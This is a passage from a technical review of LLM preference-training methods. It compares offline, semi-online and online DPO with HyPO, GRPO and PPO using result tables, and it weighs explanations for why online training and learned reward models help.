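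HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues derive from this analysis, keeps DPO's loss on the dataset and adds a KL penalty computed on new responses. It needs no reward model, because the penalty requires only the probabilities from the policy and the reference model. The table shows results for Pythia models summarising Reddit posts, averaged over three seeds.

| Parameters | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
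| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain is only about two standard errors for the smaller model but about five for the larger one. New responses can therefore help even when nobody labels them. HyPO estimates the penalty's gradient from samples without a baseline, so its updates contain some of the same noise as a policy gradient, but it still beat DPO. Song and colleagues note that PPO has a higher win rate in earlier work, so a better KL penalty probably explains only part of PPO's lead on this task.

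### Refreshing the responses during training

Lanchantin and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model and varied how often the copy of the model that generates responses received the latest parameters. This copy stays fixed in offline DPO, is refreshed after every training update in online DPO, and is refreshed after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in semi-online DPO. All the methods used the same rewards, which came from a program that checked answers for maths and an 8-billion-parameter reward model for chat. The chat scores below use GPT-4o as the judge.

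| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
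| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval 2 result is the cleaner test of training on fresh responses, because the DPO runs for chat used the same settings. In the maths runs, online and semi-online DPO also updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept it fixed. Without these updates, online DPO on maths was more likely to collapse into very short responses.

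Refreshing every 100 updates was enough on maths but too unstable on chat, where 32 updates already used all 1,000 prompts once. The maths result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. Semi-online training has a practical advantage because the program can generate many responses in parallel while the policy trains.

GRPO and online DPO were almost equal on maths, differing by 0.6 points on Math500, with standard errors of about 1.2 points for each method. These errors come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the training. On chat, the order depended on the test and the judge. GRPO led by 3.9 points on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as the judge but trailed by 5.1 with an older GPT-4, and it trailed on AlpacaEval 2 with both judges. The two methods also used different KL penalties, so these small differences are weak evidence of which loss is better.

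Online DPO, like policy gradient methods, can learn only from what the policy produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey that places online DPO between offline preference training and reinforcement learning, points out this limit of online DPO. If the policy never solves a problem, there is no correct response to prefer.

### Why learning a reward model might help

The benefit of a reward model is puzzling, because it is trained on the same comparisons as DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first leads to the same policy as training directly on the comparisons. Ignoring the reference model, suppose that the reward model can represent the functions $\log\pi(y|x)$ for the available policies and no others. The reward function that fits the comparisons best is then $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training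 would have found. The policy that maximises this reward plus entropy is proportional to $e^{\log\hat\pi}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

A similar result holds with a reference model if the policy can represent the solutions. This result requires exact optimisation but, unlike Shi and colleagues' proof, does not require unlimited data. Sampling more responses doesn't help in theory either, because the reward model's labels add no information about human preferences beyond what is already in the dataset.

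In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, and used DPO with the same settings for both, so that only the data differed. For the online route, the starting policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO also improved the policy, without any new human labels.

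They examined five explanations before offering their own:

| Explanation | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New responses are valuable in themselves | theoretical argument | the labels add no information about people's preferences |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | the same penalty for both routes | the gap remained |
| Extra responses make the search easier | nearly three times as many training examples | almost no improvement |
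| Reward models make better use of varied data | comparisons between the supervised model's responses only | a further online round still helped |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | tests on held-out comparisons and best-of-N | true, but the cause was unclear |

The evidence against the first explanation is weaker than it looks. New responses cannot add information about people's preferences, but they can help apply what the reward model has learned to responses the policy is currently likely to write. The fourth test gives this view some support. When the offline pairs came from the supervised model, offline DPO roughly matched online DPO from the same starting point, and only the further online round still brought a gain. The source of the dataset's responses may therefore explain much of the original lead.

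Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A fairly simple reward function may be enough to recognise a good summary, while the policy that writes such summaries is more complicated. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will need less data than the policy to become accurate. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while offline DPO searches among all policies. Shi and colleagues give a formal example of the same idea, using two-token responses for which the reward depends on fewer features than the optimal policy does.

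A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They first tested this on two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, and a further online round added at most about one point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training did not improve results here, while a second pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

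### Objections to this explanation

Both tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better. The coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it had to score summaries without seeing the reference text. Training against an inaccurate reward model would bring little benefit, whatever caused the original gap.

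The shuffling experiment is also hard to explain this way. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs had the preference model's labels. If only those labels mattered, the shuffled data should have worked nearly as well as the ordered data, but on most tasks it did not. A simpler reward function may still help, but the policy also has to receive that function's labels on suitable responses at the right time.

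*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) confirms in experiments that DPO-type implicit rewards often generalise worse than ordinary reward models, even with the same data, loss and underlying network. It points to the way the two compute rewards as the cause, and finds that implicit rewards do worse when the tokens in the responses shift, as they can when the wording changes. It also provides evidence against the explanation that writing is harder than judging, since an implicit reward model can judge responses without being able to write good ones.

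Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a gap between judging and producing facts only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites one study that found no gap on a set of factual questions and another in which models produced answers better than they judged them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation may therefore hold for summaries but not for every RLHF task.

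This explanation also predicts that the online advantage will vanish with enough comparisons. The advantage stayed about the same at every dataset size tested, which the paper attributes to even the full dataset being far too small. That may be right, but it means the experiment could not have provided evidence against the explanation.

### How much gradient variance can explain

Gradient variance is a poor explanation for why offline DPO did worse than online methods, since the online methods have noise from sampling responses and offline DPO does not. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training DPO on fresh responses brought it up to about the level of GRPO without changing the loss, so the gap in that setting came mostly from the data.

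The matching scores do not show that the noise was small, because noise could have slowed online DPO and GRPO equally. Online DPO's updates are noisy too. At the start of training, they have the same form as P3O's pairwise policy gradient, with β/2 in place of half the difference in reward, and both depend on which responses are sampled from the policy.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing GRPO's group size. GRPO scored 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on Math500 with 4, 8 and 12 responses per prompt. More responses reduce the noise, so the gain from 4 to 8 may mean that noise limited the smallest groups. But the standard errors are about 1.3 points, and larger groups also give more chances of finding a correct answer.

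The results might differ for longer responses. Lanchantin and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens and Swamy and colleagues at 53, while the collapses in Li and colleagues' critic-free runs occurred with responses of up to 8,192. Online DPO also sums the scores of all the tokens in a response, so its noise should grow with length, as a policy gradient's does. DPO might be more stable because it limits the weight of each pair to β, however large the difference in reward, but none of these four studies tested this at such lengths.

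None of them trained PPO with a critic either, so GRPO's near tie with online DPO isn't evidence about the critic's bias, which seemed to be a serious problem in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue runs. A useful experiment would train PPO at several values of λ alongside GRPO and online DPO, using the same prompts, reward model and number of new responses. If PPO did worse than the other two at λ=0.95 but matched them at λ=1, the critic's bias would be the likely cause. If it matched them only with larger batches, noise would be the more likely cause.
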